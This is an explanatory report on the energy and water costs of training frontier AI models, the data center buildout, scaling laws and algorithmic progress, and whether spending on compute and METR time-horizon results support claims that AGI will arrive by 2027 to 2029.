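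Epoch AI's estimates of Grok 4's total training FLOP and chip-hours are consistent only if each chip performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 57% of its peak. That is much higher than the utilization Epoch AI assumes elsewhere. xAI may have done part of the training with less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. Alternatively, the FLOP estimate may be too high or the chip-hour estimate too low. Epoch AI warns that both rely on often vague public statements by xAI. The run probably used several hundred GWh, but it's hard to be more precise.

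Grok 4's final training run used an estimated 310 GWh, about what a data center drawing one gigawatt would use in 13 days. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* compares this with the total energy, not only electricity, that a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If final runs took the same share of xAI's research energy as they did of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, developing Grok 4 as a whole would have used about ten times as much, or roughly 3,200 GWh. That is a guess, since xAI may work differently and energy use doesn't follow spending exactly.

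### Water

Many data centers cool their chips with water, part of which evaporates in cooling towers and carries the heat away. Most power plants that burn fuel need cooling water too, so generating a data center's electricity uses additional water, often many miles away.

Estimates also differ in whether "water use" means withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. A power plant that takes in river water, warms it and returns nearly all of it withdraws a lot of water but consumes little.

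Li, Yang and colleagues estimated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in Microsoft's US data centers could evaporate 700,000 liters of fresh water on site. They had to calculate this because the real number was secret. Adding the water used to generate the electricity brings the total to 5.4 million liters, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. The usually quoted 700,000 liters is 13% of that total. Both estimates exclude the water GPT-3 used to answer requests after training.

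Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 750 million liters of water, roughly 140 times the total for GPT-3. About three-quarters of this is on-site evaporation at xAI's data center, calculated from an industry average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour rather than measurements of that building. The rest is water for gas-fired power, at about 0.6 liters per kilowatt-hour.

On-site water use can be close to zero. Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI. At least six of its seven US sites will be cooled by liquid that circulates in a closed loop instead of evaporating, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Closed loops need more electricity than evaporative cooling, so extra water use at power plants may offset some of the on-site savings.

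In 2025, the French developer Mistral AI published an audit of its model Large 2 in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. The company did the audit with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The audit covered far more than Li and colleagues did, including building data centers, manufacturing servers, running the model and powering users' devices. The total was 281 million liters of water. Carbone 4 says that manufacturing accounts for a significant share of the total environmental footprint, but that a lack of data makes this share hard to measure.

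Mistral's total of 281,000 cubic meters of water covers both training and 18 months of operation, as The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* explains. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* wrongly attributes all of it to training. Mistral is partly to blame for the error, because its announcement introduces the numbers as the footprint of training.

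Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 consumed 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. This figure excludes training and, as *Expert Assessment* points out, the water used to generate electricity. Because it is a median, it would also stay the same if a few very long tasks used most of the water.

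*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) correctly reports an estimate that a chatbot uses 500 milliliters of water for 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 milliliters per response. This estimate is very often misquoted as half a liter for every response. Google's figure is much lower, but it is for a newer system and counts only the water used on site.

People also confuse water withdrawal with consumption. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027, more than four to six times Denmark's annual withdrawal. *Expert Assessment* restates the comparison using Denmark's annual consumption, which is a different quantity. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* calls the same range AI's "water footprint", which readers could easily take to mean water that is permanently lost.

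The harm from using a liter of water depends on where it comes from. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that the US West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's water scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water used in dry places. Fewer than a third of data center operators track how efficiently they use water, so a company willing to publish accurate figures might not have them.

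### Training's share of data center electricity

Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand. In 2025, electricity use rose by 17% across all data centers and by 50% in those that focus on AI.

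By these figures, the final training run of Grok 4 used a lot of electricity compared with a town, but only about 0.06% of what data centers used in 2025, or 0.12% if the worked example is closer to the truth. Even the rough guess of 3,200 GWh for all of the model's development is less than 1% of that total.

How much of the rest goes to inference is uncertain, because neither the IEA's totals nor companies' energy reports separate it from training. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* attributes uncertainty about energy totals in general to opaque disclosures and inconsistent methods. Serving users took less than half of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, so if energy use were proportional to spending, training and research would account for most of the electricity these two companies use.

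Inference may well use most of the electricity that AI consumes worldwide, but there isn't enough data to be sure. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and many of the other users run models without training large ones.

Simple chatbot questions are not the main reason for the growth. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 TWh a year. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

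Video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text generation, according to the IEA. Energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep giving AI more tasks and more demanding ones.

### How much of the announced capacity exists

The Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts (MW) publicly announced since early 2021, and describes the proposed capacity as unprecedented. Because announcements are easy to make, researchers compare them with satellite images, building permits and regulatory filings to find out which data centers exist.

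Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible from above. When it knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies the number by the power each one needs, which is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists these as the largest sites in November 2026:

- New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW
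- Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, at about 946 MW
- Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW

The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The estimates of each site's power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's 10% lead could be an error. They cover only the computing equipment, and cooling adds roughly 20% to 40%. They also don't measure how much power a site actually uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still lists Colossus 2 as the largest site by computing capacity.

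The growth is clear despite the error margins. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The IEA, which does its own satellite tracking, reports that the capacity of data centers designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months.

Abilene is the best site for comparing a schedule with what happened. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each of the eight buildings from images, filings and company statements. The due dates for the later buildings come from Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* and from permits examined in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

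| Buildings | Due | Running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | Late September 2025 |
| 2 | December 2025 | About December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | Late May 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate; still offline in June according to Cleanview |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By September 10, 2026, according to Oracle |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | About November 1, 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, without confirmation from Oracle |

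The first two buildings opened on time, and the others were roughly two to four months late. If the last two are running, OpenAI's partners still met the 2026 completion target reported in heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

Estimates of data center power based on overhead images can be too high, because a building that looks finished may still be empty. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that the Abilene data center had 0.6 gigawatts (GW) running in four buildings. Oracle then said that only 0.2 GW was operational, in two buildings, and a later version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lowered the estimate to 0.3 GW.

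Stargate's seven US sites are supposed to reach more than 9 GW by 2029, counting cooling. Abilene's first two buildings, about 3% of that capacity, opened on schedule. The next four, another 7%, opened late, and the last two would add 3%. Most of the remaining capacity isn't late yet, because Epoch AI expects five of the other six sites to be complete in the last quarter of 2028. None of the six had any capacity running in April 2026. The site in Shackelford County, Texas, still had none in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

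The New Mexico site is the most likely to be delayed, because it needs a gas pipeline. The pipeline won't be ready until February 2027, after the state twice refused its route (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which could let Oracle delay payments if events outside its control hold up the site. Oracle says the project is on schedule (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated that month, a week before the notice became public, still projected completion in late 2028.

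New announcements keep adding to the total. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus would be larger than all seven Stargate sites combined. Epoch AI's list of planned sites includes only projects that have started construction and look likely to be completed. The largest is a Microsoft site of about 2.3 GW.

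Critics of the buildout exaggerate too. People repeated a claim that half of the US data centers due in 2026 were delayed until it became a claim that half had been cancelled. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with its own tracking data, disputes both versions. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending its data, but the Abilene record also shows delays of months, not a collapse.

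### Power as a limit on growth

Even companies with enough money can't get power immediately. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven, Cleanview reports, and lead times for the large gas turbines that utilities use also reached seven years. OpenAI's partners decided to build their own power plants with smaller turbines based on jet engines. Cleanview used permits and satellite images to confirm a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene that took 13 months to build.

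This approach has its own problems. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. The IEA calculates that a site running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. New Carlisle, which uses the ordinary grid, passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much. Delays in getting power also seem to have been one reason OpenAI dropped a 600 MW expansion at Abilene, since newer chips would have been on sale by the time the power was available.

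The price of electricity matters much less to AI companies than the time it takes to get it. At the rates Epoch AI assumed, the electricity for Grok 4 would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million, or 5% to 13% of the estimated cost of the run. Ostrovsky argues that companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. xAI once brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Ostrovsky expects training runs to need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The largest US power plant can produce about 7 GW, but companies could train one model across several linked data centers.

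Local opposition may be harder to overcome. It was a major issue in the November 2026 US midterm elections, and several winning Democrats had promised tighter scrutiny of data centers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*.

Epoch AI estimates that the first buildings at the Abilene data center took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. At that pace, most of the capacity that will be running at the end of 2027 was already under construction, and visible to satellites, by late summer 2026. A prediction of AGI by 2027 that depends on far more computing capacity than this would be hard to believe, though the same objection wouldn't apply to one that depends on better methods.

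The energy and water used in training show that the companies are building, not just making announcements. They can't show how close the companies are to AGI, because electricity use depends on the amount of computing and doesn't measure the quality of the resulting model. If two companies train equally good models but one wastes half its chip time, that company uses more energy without getting any closer to AGI.

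### Whether AGI could justify the costs

Many people object that a promise as uncertain as AGI can't justify this use of energy and water. The harms come before any benefit, and they often fall on people who had no say. After xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis for the data center that trained Grok 4, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods, according to Ostrovsky. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states to data centers. A gas plant can also run for decades whether or not AGI arrives. And if the promised benefit is large enough, it can seem to justify any harm, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

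Defenders can reply that the overall burden is still modest and that the benefits don't depend on AGI. Data centers produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that. Electricity prices in states with many data centers often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035, nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centers to use in 2030.

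The savings are the weakest part of this reply. They depend on companies overcoming barriers to adoption, and Ostrovsky notes that many of the possible savings would come from older kinds of machine learning rather than the language models driving demand. Low global totals also don't help people who live beside the turbines. Pollution controls and rules that make data centers pay for their own grid upgrades could help them.

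The rest of the reply works well for existing data centers, because people are paying to use them, but less well for a 10 GW campus that nobody has built. Today's customers don't need that much capacity, so the case for building it depends on how much AI people will want several years from now, and therefore partly on whether the forecasts of AGI are right.

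## How much capability more training compute buys

A 10 GW campus is worth building only if models trained with much more compute turn out to be much more capable. Researchers have measured one part of that relationship carefully, the effect of compute on a model's prediction error. They summarize it in a scaling law, a fitted formula whose basic form *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as

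*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *L*∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The other term is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

The best-known early fit is in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and fitted a curve with no floor and an α of about 0.05. On this curve, ten times the compute cuts the total loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. They saw no flattening in their data but expected it eventually, since loss can't reach zero.

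Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor and put it at 1.69. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the reducible error in their fit falls with an α of about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes 30% of it. That sounds much better than 11%, but it is 30% of a smaller quantity. The two formulas describe similar data and only come apart at large scale. This table starts both at a loss of 2.67, where the first tenfold increase has the same effect on each:

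| Training compute | Loss with no floor (α = 0.05) | Loss with a floor of 1.69 (α = 0.154) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 10 times | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 100 times | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 times | 1.89 | 2.03 |
| 10,000 times | 1.69 | 1.93 |

On the curve with a floor, the first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by 11% and the fourth by only 5%.

Gains may slow even sooner than that. A curve with two exponents, about 0.21 at small scale and 0.03 at large scale, better fits the models in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. But the largest of those models used only about 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, several hundred thousand times less than Grok 4, so the pattern may not hold for today's biggest models.

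Companies can predict loss well. OpenAI fitted a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A company planning a bigger run therefore has a good idea of what loss the model will reach, but knows much less about what the model will be able to do.

### Balancing model size and data

The same compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

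They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute but had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and was cheaper to run. For about two years, developers had put a lot of compute into models that were too big for their data. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and traced its disagreement with the Chinchilla result to differences in FLOP counting and training settings.

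The corrected rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, which isn't always what a company wants. The earlier example model, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, has 100 tokens per weight. Under the rule, the same 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with about 224 billion weights on 4.5 trillion tokens. That model would have a lower loss, but each token it produced would take more than twice as much compute, so companies with many users often choose the smaller model.

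Equal scaling also makes text a constraint, because 100 times the compute calls for ten times the text.

### Lower error and ability at tasks

Lower loss is valuable only if it makes a model better at useful tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

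*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same, even when the model's size and design change. This partly conflicts with Lourie and colleagues, who saw irregular results on most tasks even with fixed data. However, an average over many tasks can be smooth even when results on the individual tasks are irregular.

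In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points.

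At that rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by increasing compute alone would take about 500 times as much training compute as GPT-4 used. Each further improvement of the same size would take another 500-fold increase.

AGI has to be good at almost everything, but average performance can rise while large gaps remain. The sudden jumps that Lourie and colleagues found could close some of those gaps earlier than a smooth curve would suggest.

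### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until then, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. By the Llama estimates, gaining the same 0.56 points through compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much as GPT-4.5 used, or 16 to 106 times depending on the Llama family.

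Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stages that follow it. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that these methods reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving varies between benchmarks. A developer who used to need 100 units for pre-training and 1 for post-training could get the same result from 10 and 1, cutting the total from 101 to 11.

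OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the training tasks to do this well on such a large model while competitors were taking its customers. OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run of its best model got smaller.

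Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs because reinforcement learning couldn't keep producing gains with so little compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. From then on, developers would have to increase their total training compute to scale up reinforcement learning further.

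That prediction, made in September 2025, seems to have been right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP total, but Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips, all older and slower than Astra's. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* mistakenly describes Astra's chips as 100,000 server racks, which at 72 chips each would hold 7.2 million chips, far more than OpenAI has.

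Even the new runs use a small part of the companies' compute. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 MW for about two months, when the company had gigawatts. That is at most about 290 GWh, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. He estimates that the leading companies use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference. He gives several reasons why they don't use all of it for one run, including that large clusters are hard to coordinate and that generating more attempts in reinforcement learning doesn't always help.

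### Computation at inference and the cost of a completed task

Reasoning models also shift some of the cost from training to use. They write out long reasoning before they answer, and a user can run them several times on the same problem. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, at ten times the cost. Repeated attempts only help if someone can tell which one worked, so they suit code with automatic tests better than business strategy.

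The price of one answer is therefore a poor measure of cost. If failures are easy to spot and the user simply tries again, then

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs an average of $5 per completed task. A better model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33 per completed task. Expensive training can therefore pay for itself even if the resulting model costs more per attempt.

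The IEA's findings on energy suggest that the cost of doing a given task falls quickly, while the hardest task a model can do may cost more than last year's hardest task did. An AGI that could do any job but cost more than a person would have much less economic effect than the company leaders describe.

Customers seem to find the price acceptable for the work they already buy. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million (apparently per year), and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. That revenue shows that customers value the results, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the models complete.

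### How much of the progress comes from spending

Most developers no longer disclose their models' training compute, so most recent figures are estimates. Epoch AI looked for undisclosed large models partly by searching for high benchmark scores, a method that would miss a large training run that produced a weak model.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
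| Chinchilla | 2022 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, the first that Epoch AI put above this level |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Training compute grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth for the largest runs at about fivefold a year, which would mean roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030.

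The largest runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute, so compute grew at most about 1.6-fold a year. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its rivals.

Better methods account for much of the rest. Researchers measure their effect as algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. The common estimate of about three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and colleagues estimate six, but their range runs from one, meaning no progress, to 50. Using the Llama 3.1 family alone, they estimate 20. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 2.1.

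Compute growth and efficiency growth multiply, so their shares of progress depend on their logarithms:

share owed to compute = ln(compute growth) ÷ [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth)]

| Efficiency gain per year | Share owed to compute if it grows 5 times a year | Share if it grows 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 68% | 39% |
| 3 times | 59% | 30% |
| 6 times | 47% | 21% |
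| 20 times | 35% | 14% |
| 50 times | 29% | 11% |

Estimates of how much recent progress came from bigger training runs range from about a tenth to two-thirds. The share due to higher spending is even smaller, because the chips needed for a given amount of computation also get cheaper.

Better methods probably come partly from compute, contrary to what this split assumes. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use most of the companies' research compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds that most of the gains in efficiency depend on scale. For instance, switching from Kaplan's recommendations to Hoffmann's helps a large run more than a small one. If a company stopped increasing its compute, its methods would probably improve more slowly too.

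### Whether the returns are diminishing

The scaling law describes diminishing returns to training compute. The argument is over whether companies can keep multiplying compute, and whether the resulting gains still matter.

Marcus thinks the trend has begun to fade. According to R&D World, he cites Llama 4, which "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he called "just okay" after years of promotion by Altman. Sutton, famous for arguing that methods that use more computation win in the end, has praised Marcus for pointing out the limits of language models. LeCun points to how quickly teenagers learn to drive, which suggests that the method itself may be wrong.

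GPT-5 is poor evidence that scaling is failing, because OpenAI didn't scale up the model's final training run. GPT-5 also scored well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Llama 4 is better evidence, though its weak performance may reflect Meta's mistakes rather than a limit of scaling. Sutton may be right that better learning methods exist, but that wouldn't mean current methods have stopped working.

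Progress has also sped up since the fading was supposed to have begun. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improved by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method for detecting such accelerations is unreliable, since it raised false alarms in 38% of simulated cases where nothing had changed, but the figures show little sign of a slowdown. OpenAI claims that Astra solves 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. Brockman says that better pre-training also makes reinforcement learning more efficient, because a stronger starting model makes fewer mistakes during that stage.

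The critics haven't shown that more compute has stopped helping, but Marcus's more general point, that a fitted curve doesn't have to continue, still holds. Much of the recent speedup came from a change of method, and the critics' opponents can't assume that another method as good as reasoning will be found when it's needed.

### What slower compute growth would do to the dates

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. Epoch AI calculated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, though linked campuses could support larger runs. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest runs would reach the bottom of the single-campus range in mid-2027 and pass the top in mid-2029.

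Dylan Patel's forecasts point to a similar date. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to end 2026 with more than 5 GW each, up from about 2 GW or less in January. If each kept tripling every year, they would together have about 108 GW by the end of 2028, more than half of the roughly 200 GW he expects worldwide. Another year of tripling would take them to more than 320 GW, which exceeds his forecast for the whole world.

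*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. In the paper's model, better methods come from compute used for experiments, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

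One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend continued. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown.

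To check the model, they compared compute with time horizons in two families of AI models and found a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes that levels off somewhat at the top. They don't consider this decisive. METR, the nonprofit that developed the time horizon measure, has found that faster compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. OpenAI's plans have also grown since 2025, so the slowdown could start later than the projections assumed.

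The model also excludes, by assumption, the possibility that AI systems could do the work of researchers and find better methods without much more compute, which could speed up progress even as compute growth slowed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, that more investment in methods will partly offset this, and that AI research will be substantially automated once horizons reach tens of hours. In its calculations, the date when AI can complete month-long tasks depends more on the growth rate of horizons than on their current length. Doubling the doubling time would delay that date by 4.8 years, while an error of a factor of two in today's horizon would shift it by only 0.6 years.

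### Whether more spending will produce AGI by the claimed dates

Most of the claims that give a date for AGI put it between 2027 and 2029. If training compute grows fivefold each year for the two years to the end of 2028, it will be 25 times larger. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, that alone would add about 0.54 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods would add another 0.2 to 1.0 points, with a central estimate of 0.6. The total of about 1.1 points is close to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If compute for the best models' final training runs grows only as fast as it did after GPT-4, it would add about 0.16 points instead of 0.54.

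So the companies can reasonably expect their spending to buy a large improvement by the claimed dates. This scale can't show whether that improvement would amount to AGI, because no score on it corresponds to AGI. Some older forecasts had a similar gap. They estimated when companies could afford as much computation as a human brain performs, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they assumed this would be enough for AGI without demonstrating it.

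Whether more compute is enough also depends on the definition of AGI. Brockman's definition allows for uneven quality, and current models already do many computer tasks, so one more step of that size might be enough. Hassabis requires continual learning and original discovery on the level of Einstein's. Scaling studies don't plot either ability against compute, so they give little reason to expect that a bigger run will produce them.

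The scaling evidence suggests that the spending could produce AGI by 2028 or 2029, but not that it probably will. A confident forecast for those years needs other evidence, such as signs that current systems are already close to AGI or that AI is speeding up its own development. Compute will probably grow more slowly after about 2029, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then and AI hasn't taken over much of the research, AGI could take many more years.

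## What tests of current systems show

Whatever AI systems cost to train, tests can show how much of the work required by a definition of AGI they can already do. Many forecasts of AGI rely on METR's time horizon, so it matters how METR measures it.

### Time horizons

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people as they do them.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores the attempts.
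3. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the success rate falls as the human time rises.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ]

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the time horizon, and *b* how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the AI runs. A model with a five-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to do a task that takes a person five hours.

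A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes but reached 80% only on tasks lasting 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If success rates follow the same curve for shorter tasks, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes.

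*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of METR's series in round numbers. The table adds Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
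| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the recent doubling time between 2.1 and 4.8 months. Progress looks faster than before even at the slow end, but the range is too wide to tell how much faster.

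The uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, and only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of those, METR can't find the task length at which the model starts to fail. METR therefore considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours would cost $2.25 million at $150 an hour.

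METR updated its evidence on publicly available models on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast, and that they are getting harder to measure because models improve too quickly for METR to write harder tests in time. The paper also examines how well the time horizon method still works and how to estimate the difficulty of tasks.

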